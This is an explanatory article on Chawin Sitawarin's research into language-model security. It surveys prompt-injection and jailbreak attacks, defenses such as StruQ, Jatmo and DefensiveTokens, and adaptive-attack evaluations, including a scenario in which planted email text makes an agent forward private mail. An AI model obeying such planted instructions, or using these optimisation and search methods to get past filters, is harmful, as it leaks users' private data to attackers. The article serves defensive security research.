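# Chawin Sitawarin on the security of large language models

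## Who is Chawin Sitawarin, and where does the view come from?

Chawin Sitawarin is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on the security of machine learning. Sitawarin regards attacks on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) as an unsolved problem, and thinks a defense should be trusted only after it has withstood attackers who know how it works and adapt their attacks to beat it. Sitawarin also thinks that training a model to resist attacks will not be enough, and that engineers have to build protection into the system around the model.

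That last argument comes from Sitawarin's own doctoral dissertation, *New Perspectives on Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2024), which calls the wider problem of deliberately misleading inputs "far from solved". The evidence about language models comes mostly from joint papers. For example, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which has fourteen authors, including Sitawarin.

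The career outlined in Sitawarin's CV began with a Thai government scholarship in 2013 and a degree in electrical engineering from Princeton in 2018. That year Sitawarin also co-wrote a paper on road signs that deceive self-driving cars. From 2018 to 2024 Sitawarin did a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, under David Wagner, who had already broken many defenses with Nicholas Carlini. Carlini, by then at Google, hosted Sitawarin there as a part-time student researcher in 2021 and 2022, and later sat on the dissertation committee. As a postdoc at Meta, Sitawarin worked on the related subject of what generative models memorise and the privacy and copyright risks that follow. Sitawarin has worked on AI security and privacy at Google DeepMind since 2025.

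The public record is nearly all technical. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists at least 38 papers from 2017 to 2025 in its entry *Chawin Sitawarin*, and every paper selected for the CV has co-authors. There are also slides from two talks in 2022 and a few lines on Sitawarin's homepage, which describe a broad interest in security and privacy with a recent turn to language models. Sitawarin signed the claims in the joint papers, but they are somewhat weaker evidence of Sitawarin's own views than the dissertation. That makes the dissertation an unusually important source, although its acknowledgements name ten collaborators on the research.

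### One message in the inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent (a language model that can call tools, for example to read mail or change files) to summarise the day's unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains text telling the agent to forward private mail to an outside address. If the agent complies, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, in which instructions planted in data that a model reads divert it from the user's task. More precisely, this is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never types anything into the agent.

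A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker, and the victim is the developer or whoever the output later harms. In the mail case, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have had an account with the service. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by their purpose. A jailbreaker wants to get harmful knowledge out of the model, while someone who plants instructions wants to trigger a malicious action from a distance.

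The difference matters for defense. A developer can train a model to refuse weapon directions no matter who asks. But forwarding mail is ordinary for an agent when its user wants it. The problem with the stranger's request is its source, so a list of forbidden actions does not help much.

Whether the agent is safe depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the stranger wants private mail and can send messages. An attacker with white-box access knows all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Sitawarin notes that outsiders normally have only black-box access to a system in service. Even so, the stranger could use a transfer attack, perfecting the message on a freely available model and then mailing it to someone whose agent runs on a different one.

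Suppose the company behind the agent adds a filter for suspicious mail. The easy way to test it is static evaluation, which uses a fixed list of known attacks. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks (or of attacked tasks) in which the attacker reaches the goal. But nobody wrote the messages on the list with this filter in mind. An adaptive attacker knows about the filter and changes the message to get past it, so a low success rate on the list is little evidence that the filter would stop such an attacker.

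The filter is a system-level defense, meaning a protection around the model, like access control, monitoring or limits on tools. Retraining the model to ignore the stranger and go on summarising would be a model-level defense. Sitawarin argues in the dissertation for having both.

### Small changes to pictures

Distrust of static tests is older than chatbots. It grew out of work on image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. Sitawarin reproduces two well-known cases. In one, a classifier mislabels a picture whose pixel values have each changed by at most 0.007, too little for a person to notice. In the other, a pair of glasses makes a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else.

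An attacker with white-box access can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would increase the model's error, and by how much. Together, these values form the gradient. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction of the gradient, trims the total change if it exceeds a set limit, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent. Many defenses that later failed had seemed to work because testers relied on misleading gradients.

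Adversarial training is the standard model-level answer: train the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Written as an optimisation problem, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta:\,\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

*f* is the model, *θ* its parameters, *x* a training image and *y* its correct label. The attacker adds a change *δ* to the image. ‖*δ*‖ₚ is the size of that change under a chosen measure (when *p* is infinity, it is the largest change to any single pixel value), and *ε* is the maximum size allowed. *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and 𝔼 is the average over the training data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the worst permitted change to each image. In the outer minimisation, the developer adjusts the parameters so that even these changes do little damage.

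Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. A model trained against a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one. According to the dissertation, companies rarely deploy adversarial training because the resulting models are often less accurate on ordinary inputs and the training is expensive.

The limit *ε* is a convenience. Sitawarin cares whether the input keeps the meaning the attacker needs, for example that the cat still looks like a cat or the malware still delivers its payload. The attacker has even more freedom with the message in the inbox, which doesn't have to closely resemble any innocent message as long as the agent reads it.

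### Three rounds of broken defenses

By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify altered images correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting such images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and bypassed them all. Some of the detectors' original tests had relied on weak early attacks, and most had not shown that an attacker who knew about the detector would fail. Six detectors did much worse than claimed even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there.

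One defense added an extra category to the classifier for altered images and trained the network to use it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of the altered images that Carlini and Wagner had made against the unprotected network. When they ran the same attack against the protected network, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average.

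The hardest detector to beat ran a randomised network many times on each image and flagged the image if the network's answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. They found that their objective was poorly suited to gradient descent, replaced it, and reached 98% success, though on MNIST the changes were becoming almost visible. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defense worked reasonably well.

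A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defenses from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which were said to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the defense had degraded the gradients an attacker would follow to find them. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

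A defense can spoil the gradient in several ways. If it rounds off pixel values, the gradient is zero or does not exist. If it alters the image at random, each calculation gives a different gradient, and if it chains together many computations, the gradient may shrink to nothing or blow up. The remedy for rounding and similar steps was to run the real defense forwards but substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. The remedy for randomness was to average the gradient over many random draws. One of the nine defenses resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed a broader attack over the random choices as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and averaging over the draws reduced that to zero.

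The claims made for adversarial training held up in the same exercise, although the model was far from secure. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues also defined the test that the other defenses had failed, the adaptive attack, which someone designs after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. They also pointed out that an attacker has to find only one way through, whereas a defender has to show that there is none.

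Researchers increasingly followed this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no new defenses were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from the main conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one below its published figure, usually with simpler attacks than the designers had tried.

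The designers had mostly done what the earlier papers asked, but it had not been enough. Many had reused an attack that broke a previous defense without rethinking it for the new one. Others had given their attack an objective it could achieve without fooling the model. One defense was a classifier with a separate detector for each class. Its designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, when fooling one would have been enough. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that these designers had done everything right, but attacking one class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

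Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defense, since for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. Passing a particular test, even a demanding one, therefore proves rather little, and no defense can ever pass for good. Confidence in a defense that hasn't been broken depends on how hard capable people have tried to break it. Tramèr and Carlini both later wrote papers with Sitawarin.

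### A random defense, tested again

Sitawarin's clearest contribution to this tradition is *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022), a study of defenses that alter images at random. The study started from a 2019 system called Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which puts several copies of an image through random sequences of changes, such as rotation, blurring and JPEG compression, and combines the network's answers. BaRT's designers had reported 36% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training.

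The attack behind the 36% was the state of the art at the time, according to slides from the conference talk by Sitawarin and colleagues. It combined the two remedies from 2018, the smooth approximation and the averaging. BaRT's designers could not release their code, so the Berkeley group rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The group also built its own version, which used only transformations with exact gradients, and ran an automated search for the most robust settings.

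| Defense and images | No attack | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt BaRT, Imagenette | 88% | 52% | 25% |
| Tuned version, Imagenette | 89% | 71% | 6% |
| Tuned version, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 34% | 30% |

The fall from 52% to 25% shows the effect of better gradients for the attacker, because the defense is the same in both cases. The 25% is not directly comparable with the published 36%, which came from the original system on the full ImageNet. The earlier attack had made the defense look more secure than it was. It used a technique that had exposed false security in 2018, with small neural networks serving as smooth approximations of the transformations. Each output pixel in those networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, in images 224 pixels across, so the networks could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further. Ignoring the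 transformations entirely gave a better attack (36%) than approximating them did.

The problem for the tuned version was noise, because every random draw gives a slightly different gradient. When the draws disagree, the attack makes slow progress and looks weaker than it is. Sitawarin and colleagues changed the loss, the weighting of gradients inside the network and the method of taking steps to make the draws agree more or the noise matter less. AutoAttack, a standard automated set of attacks, left the Imagenette model at 85% accuracy, which would have suggested that the model was nearly invulnerable. On CIFAR-10, however, the older attack had already caused most of the drop in accuracy, so the amount by which robustness was overstated varied a good deal with the data.

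According to slides for a workshop talk on the same study, the field needed an accurate way to measure randomised defenses, which Sitawarin and colleagues were studying, before anyone could say whether they worked. When measured with the better tool, ordinary adversarial training did better than the random defense. It kept 37% accuracy under attack on Imagenette, though accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95% to 78%. Adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its accuracy under attack from 6% to only about 9%, apparently because even 50 steps of the new attack were too few to give the model strong examples to learn from.

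## Can a model be trained to ignore instructions hidden in data?

So far, models can only partly be trained to ignore instructions hidden in data. Training stops most attacks that people write by hand, but attacks that software optimises against a particular model still often succeed. Sitawarin co-wrote three defenses of this kind between 2023 and 2025, all of which attribute the vulnerability to the same cause.

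A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which words are instructions and which are material to work on. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare this with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce one of the control tones, and people used it to make free calls. Engineers fixed the problem by separating the control signals from the voices. Database designers later dealt with a similar flaw in much the same way.

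*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) adds a second cause, which is instruction tuning. A base model, which has had only the first stage of training, just continues whatever text it gets. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, which makes it useful but also teaches it to follow instructions wherever they appear.

### A model for a single task

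Jatmo is meant to avoid both causes. To summarise product reviews, for example, a developer collects harmless sample reviews, has an ordinary instruction-tuned model summarise them, and trains a base model on the resulting pairs. The new model takes in reviews and outputs summaries. Nobody gives it instructions, so in theory it never learns to follow them. A developer without sample reviews can have GPT-4 generate them.

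Piet and colleagues built models for seven tasks, including translation and detecting toxic comments, using 400 or fewer examples for each. They attacked the models with ten injections from a public contest and three they wrote for each task. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had served as the teacher, and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. The Jatmo models' output quality stayed within 2% of the teacher's. An attack counted only if the model printed the attacker's word and nothing else. This strict rule seems to have missed few partial successes, since a manual check of 3,900 attacks on one task found only four.

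The main drawback is that every task needs its own model. That rules out chatbots and would rule out a mail agent that has to do whatever its user asks.

Jatmo did less well in an independent test, *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025), which rebuilt it on three small open models that summarised reviews of beauty products. Attacks on these models succeeded about 10%, 11% and 25% of the time, compared with 100% against a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the same reviews. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn to follow instructions to some extent from the tutorials and programming forums in their training data. If so, Jatmo's premise is only roughly true. The models that wrote better summaries were also easier to hijack, though four very different models are weak evidence of a trend. The test used only 72 attack prompts for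 each of two goals, and none of the three models was the one Piet and colleagues used, so it doesn't show that their original figure was wrong.

### Separate places for instructions and data

StruQ keeps a general-purpose model but separates instructions from data in its input. Ordinary software, called the front end, labels each part with reserved markers, which the model reads as special symbols. The front end also deletes any marker text it finds in the data, repeating the search until none remains, because deleting one marker can leave behind text that forms another.

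The model has to learn to use the markers, so Chen and colleagues start from a base model and change the usual instruction tuning. They leave half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example includes data, they plant a second instruction in it, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the first task look finished. The correct output is always the answer to the real instruction. The planted instructions come from the same collection as the real ones, so the model can't recognise them by their wording and has to learn to identify them by their position.

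In the mail example, the front end would put the user's request for a summary in the instruction place and the unread messages, including the stranger's, in the data place. If the stranger had forged a marker to make part of the message look like a new request from the user, the filter would remove the marker. The model would then find the demand to forward private mail in the data place, where it has learned to ignore instructions, and should carry on summarising. The filter is ordinary code that works the same way every time, but the model's behaviour is only a learned tendency. If the model obeyed the demand, nothing else in StruQ would stop the mail from going out.

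Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two models, Llama and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. The attacker tried to make the model print a particular word. The first three rows of the table give attack success rates, and the last row gives a measure of usefulness.

| Test | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
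| Attack written by a language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Attack optimised with gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |
| Answers judged better than a reference model's | 67.2% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

The gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is related to the attacks on pictures. It uses white-box access to find a string of apparent gibberish that makes the attacker's chosen output more likely, and it needs about 256,000 queries for each message. The attack in the second row needs about 100 queries and no access to the model's parameters, so it is probably closer to what the stranger could do.

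Chen and colleagues think the automated attacks got through because they tailored each injection to the user's task, while StruQ was trained on generic ones. They also tested their filter against near-copies of the markers, and these attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. They did not consider StruQ fully secure, and other researchers later broke it with attacks designed for it. StruQ also needs an application that can separate instructions from data in advance, so it does not suit open-ended chat.

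### Five extra tokens

Training a model this way changes it for every developer who uses it, including those who process only trusted text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), by Chen, Wang and colleagues including Sitawarin, Carlini and Wagner, describes a defense that developers can switch on and off.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A DefensiveToken is an extra token that corresponds to no word. The company that makes the model finds its numbers by solving

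$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_{\theta}\big(y \mid [t;x]\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, which contains a planted instruction in up to half of the cases, and *y* is the undefended model's answer to the same input without that instruction. The embeddings *t* of the new tokens go in front of the input, and *p* is the probability that the model gives the right answer. Training leaves the model's own parameters, *θ*, fixed and adjusts only the roughly 20,000 numbers that make up the five new tokens, until putting these tokens first makes the model tend to ignore instructions in the data. These numbers end up about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary words, which suggests that no warning in plain English could have the same effect.

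Chen and colleagues tested the tokens on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On their largest benchmark, with more than 31,000 handwritten attacks, the average success rate fell from 27% to 0.24%, about as low as with retraining the whole model. On a set of tool-calling tasks, the average fell from 27% to 5%, though attacks on one model, Qwen 2.5, still succeeded 16% of the time. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

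GCG was again much harder to stop. When the attacker had full knowledge of the tokens, GCG succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2%. Retraining the model gave better protection on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured usefulness on only a few kinds of task, which later turned out to matter. None of the three defenses deals with jailbreaks.

### Training Gemini

These tests used mostly small models, and the attacker's goal was usually no more harmful than making the model print a word. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's own model with private data at stake. Sitawarin is one of the paper's fourteen authors but is credited only with helping to write it, so the evidence comes from colleagues' experiments.

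The threat model is close to the inbox example. A user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a meeting invitation, and the conversation also contains a secret, such as a passport number. The attacker can write the email or invitation but can't see the conversation, and wins if Gemini calls a tool that sends the secret out. Formally, the attacker wants the message

$$x^{*}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{x_{\mathrm{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{d,u}\Big[A\big(M(u,d,x_{\mathrm{adv}}),\,d\big)\Big]$$

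where *M* is Gemini, *u* the user's request and *d* the secret. *A* is 1 if the output sends *d* to the attacker and 0 otherwise. Because of the average over *d* and *u*, one message has to work on many different users. The attacker practises on invented conversations, and Shi and colleagues scored each message on new ones. They tested the model alone, without the other protections in Google's products.

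They ran three automated attacks. Two, tree of attacks and actor-critic, used language models to write and revise messages. The third, beam search, added random tokens and kept those that made success more likely. Against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, at least one attack succeeded in more than 70% of the test conversations in every scenario. Making a highly successful message cost less than $10.

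Shi and colleagues then added eight defenses from outside the model, one at a time, such as warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of the email, and classifiers. They first reused messages made against the undefended model, which is a static test, and then let the attacks adapt to each defense. The adaptive attack did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defense. The reused messages did better in the other eight, perhaps because the defended model gave the adaptive attack a noisy signal, much like the obfuscated gradients of 2018. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of security unless someone has also tried the reused messages.

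For Gemini 2.5, Google put attacks into the training itself. Shi and colleagues generated thousands of successful messages and paired them with responses in which the model did what the user had asked. They got these responses from the model by adding a warning to the prompt, and threw out any that still followed the attacker. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with old attacks, the success rate dropped from 92% against Gemini 2.0 to 18% against Gemini 2.5. New attacks, made against Gemini 2.5 itself, did much better:

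| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is about 47 percentage points, but a real attacker would pick whichever attack works best. On the calendar task, whose tool Google had left out of the training, the best attack was almost as effective as before. Shi and colleagues say they would have overrated the model if they had used only the static test.

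Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the same warning had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this case seems to have come from the warning and little from the training. Such a warning also hinders users who want to share private details. Shi and colleagues suspect that it works better in their simple test than it would in real use, and they present training as only one of several layers of defense.

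They had been testing successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Over that time the models became far more capable without a similar gain in resistance, and some that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, because they also followed planted instructions better. A weak model may look secure only because it fails to carry out what the attacker wants.

### What the training costs

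Shi and colleagues also dispute the common view that adversarial training always makes a model worse. They point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had this training, matched other top models with a score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. A model with this training can therefore be competitive, but measuring its effect would require a comparison with the same model without the training. Votes on chat answers would also be unlikely to reveal that a model tends to leave things out of email summaries.

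Researchers who looked for specific kinds of damage in 2026 found them, mostly in small models. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models two harmless, unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On one set of questions, Mistral failed to answer the second question 2% of the time when undefended, 62% with StruQ's training, and 90% with SecAlign, a later method by Wagner and other colleagues. Llama 3 with StruQ also failed 90% of the time, but its second question was in the place for data, where StruQ is supposed to ignore questions. Mistral got both questions in the instruction, so the same explanation doesn't apply. A model that learns to judge instructions by their position may learn to ignore whatever comes late in the prompt.

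Words typical of attacks also caused problems, though smaller ones. When Li and colleagues asked models to identify attacks, the two StruQ models wrongly flagged 12% and 15% of harmless prompts containing such words, while the undefended models flagged 7% and 3%. The effect was largest in separate filters, one of which wrongly flagged 9% of ordinary prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing these words.

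The mail agent faces a subtler problem, because email is full of legitimate instructions. If a colleague asks for a contract by Friday, a good summary mentions the request, but a model trained to disregard instructions in data might leave it out. The usual security test would count that omission as a success because the model did not obey. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,168 test cases in which the output differs depending on whether the model obeys a planted instruction, treats it as data or skips it.

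DefensiveTokens did badly on this measure. With them, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed in 1.9% of cases, down from 49.1%, but it skipped the text in 53.7%, up from 7.7%, so much of the apparent security came from not using the text at all. Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign that is also not Sitawarin's work, obeyed in 0.7% of cases and skipped the text in 26.1%.

None of the 48 combinations of model, defense and settings that Hermon and colleagues tried did well at avoiding both obeying the hidden text and skipping it. Gemini 3 Flash skipped the text in about 10% of cases but obeyed it in 37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed in 15% and skipped in 32%. Although greater general capability had not done much for Gemini's security, letting models reason at length before answering reduced obedience by 12.6 percentage points on average. It barely affected skipping. In 252 further cases that involved tools,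 Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but they still skipped a good deal of text.

How much skipping is acceptable depends on the application. In a simple model by Hermon and colleagues, a system should drop a suspicious passage if the probability *α* that it is malicious satisfies

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\mathrm{fid}}}{C_{\mathrm{fid}} + C_{\mathrm{sec}}}$$

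where *C*<sub>fid</sub> is the cost of losing a harmless passage and *C*<sub>sec</sub> the cost of obeying a malicious one. A translation service should keep nearly everything, and an agent that can move money should drop text on slight suspicion. This is an argument for a defense that developers can turn off, as they can with DefensiveTokens, even though the tokens themselves skip so much.

Some of this loss of usefulness is avoidable. Hermon and colleagues gave Meta SecAlign further training that ranked using the planted text as data above skipping it, and skipping it above obeying it. On document editing, a task left out of this training, skipping fell from 53.5% to 16.8% and obedience stayed at about 1%. This supports Shi and colleagues' view that resistance need not ruin a model, provided that the training also rewards using the data properly. But Hermon and colleagues used only attacks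 fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers had already broken Meta SecAlign.

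## What happens when a defense meets an attacker who adapts to it?

Most defenses fail against an attacker who adapts to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026. Sitawarin is one of its five main contributors and developed and ran the search-based attack that produced most of the results on agents.

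### Why a fixed list is not enough

The argument starts from the idea that security is about the worst case. A defense should be judged against the strongest attacker the threat model allows, because a real attacker can use the best method available. In the inbox example, a low attack success rate on a fixed list of old messages doesn't show how well the mail filter would do against that attacker.

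Nasr and colleagues argue that the list is not a fair sample of what attackers will try, because attackers can write anything and their messages will differ from the ones on the list. Designers also often use known attacks to build the defense, which makes a good score on similar attacks even less informative. Running a ready-made attack program such as GCG without adjusting it to the defense does not fix this. Nasr and colleagues think language models are tested less well in this respect than image classifiers were a decade ago.

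Persistence alone helps an attacker a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once about 87% of the time, and one who learns from the failures should do better. This calculation may not apply to a published figure of 2%, which often means that one message worked on 2% of the tasks. Sending the same message again might never work on the rest.

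The formula is probably more accurate when people write new messages each time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Attacks on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success, although some scenarios were surely harder than others.

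### Twelve defenses

Three of the twelve defenses rely on wording in the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised prompt meant to stop jailbreaks. Another three train the model: StruQ, Meta SecAlign, and Circuit Breakers, which is aimed at jailbreaks. Four use a separate classifier as a filter to look for attacks: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

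The last two defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text contains an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, the instruction to make them probably came from the data.

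The automated attacks all work in a cycle. Software proposes a message, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. The reinforcement learning version also updates the attacking model. Sitawarin's search version keeps a pool of past attempts, which a language model tries to improve, and stops after 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack against only one defense, RPO.

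Sitawarin ran the search on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated mail, calendars, bookings and workplace chat. The table compares the search's success rate with that of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

| Defense | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Meta SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% |
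| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% |

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) had reported an attack success rate of about 2% for Meta SecAlign on the full benchmark. The training greatly reduced the success of the fixed attack, which worked 35% of the time against the original Llama model, but it lowered the adaptive attack's success rate only from 100% to 96%.

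The results for GPT-5 Mini perhaps best illustrate the argument. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no defense added, so a static test would have made an ordinary model look perfectly secure. But the adaptive attack's success rates on it were well short of 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise them, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also write that prompting defenses add no robustness, although Spotlighting was associated with a drop from 75% to 47% on this model. Single runs of the search vary a lot, so that drop may or may not be real.

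PIGuard resisted best among the filters, at a price. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defenses by these results, because they mostly followed each defense's own test and the tests differ. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its steps before it reads any untrusted text. The attack could not have succeeded against such a design on most of the chosen tasks. Nasr and colleagues add that these designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out an adaptive test for systems of this general kind and leaves open whether they would survive a strong attack.

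### Sitawarin's own defenses

StruQ, a defense Sitawarin co-wrote, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested. They trained an attacking model to make a model defended by StruQ print a chosen word. Most of the successful messages posed as instructions from the system, and StruQ's training was supposed to keep the model from mistaking such messages for real instructions. The original paper had already found that optimised attacks succeeded more than half the time, so the new finding was that the defense could fail completely. The attacker could see the probability the model assigned to the chosen word, which an outsider may not be able to do.

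Jatmo was not among the twelve, but Nasr and colleagues cite it as an example of a defense tested on a fixed set of known attacks. Sitawarin therefore co-wrote a criticism of their own earlier methods as well as other people's.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. The contestants were not told which defenses they might face. Together they beat every challenge, although most submissions failed. With MELON in place, 0% to 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model.

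Sitawarin's search attack and human contestants both tried 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while each scenario was beaten by at least one contestant. This comparison favours the people, because it pools all their attempts, while the search had a single run. The search did about as well as a strong individual. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

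With image classifiers it had been the other way round, since simple programs found adversarial examples far better than any person could. For this reason Nasr and colleagues want researchers to test language models more as people test other computer systems, with experts working on each defense. They draw four lessons:

1. Small fixed tests mislead. A defense that stops almost everything in a public benchmark often turns out to be especially weak against new attacks.
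2. Automated attacks are useful, but surviving them is not proof of security. Designers should not treat any one of them as a target to pass.
3. Human attackers are still needed. Companies should tell them how the defense works, and academics should try to break their own defenses by hand and make it easy for others to try.
4. Models that judge whether an attack has worked can be wrong, and attackers can learn to exploit their mistakes.

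The StruQ experiment shows why automatic scoring needs checking. The attacking model earned a high score by repeating a word many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This didn't reveal a weakness specific to StruQ, because language models in general tend to repeat text in their input. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

### How much does this say about real attacks?

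Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all. They left for later research the question of how many resources an attacker needs. In their view, a defense that a cluster of ordinary chips can break in 24 hours is not secure in the way encryption is. This is a fair standard for claims that a defense is robust, but it does not measure how likely a stranger's email is to hijack a particular inbox.

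The search attack needed few queries when it succeeded. The median was 13 against unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37 against Meta SecAlign, and at most 110 for any pairing of model and defense. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time even without detailed knowledge of the defense, and 95% with it.

The less realistic assumption is that the attacker gets feedback. The search used the defended agent's response to each message and, for filters, their confidence scores. A stranger sending mail sees neither. The stranger might practise on another account with the same service, but practising on a different model seems much less useful. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Their best attack succeeded only about 5% of the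 time even when it could query GPT-5 directly. The attacker did not need to know what the user would ask for, however, because messages designed to work across many requests did at least as well as messages tailored to one.

The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues also favored attackers, who could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. The researchers describe their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

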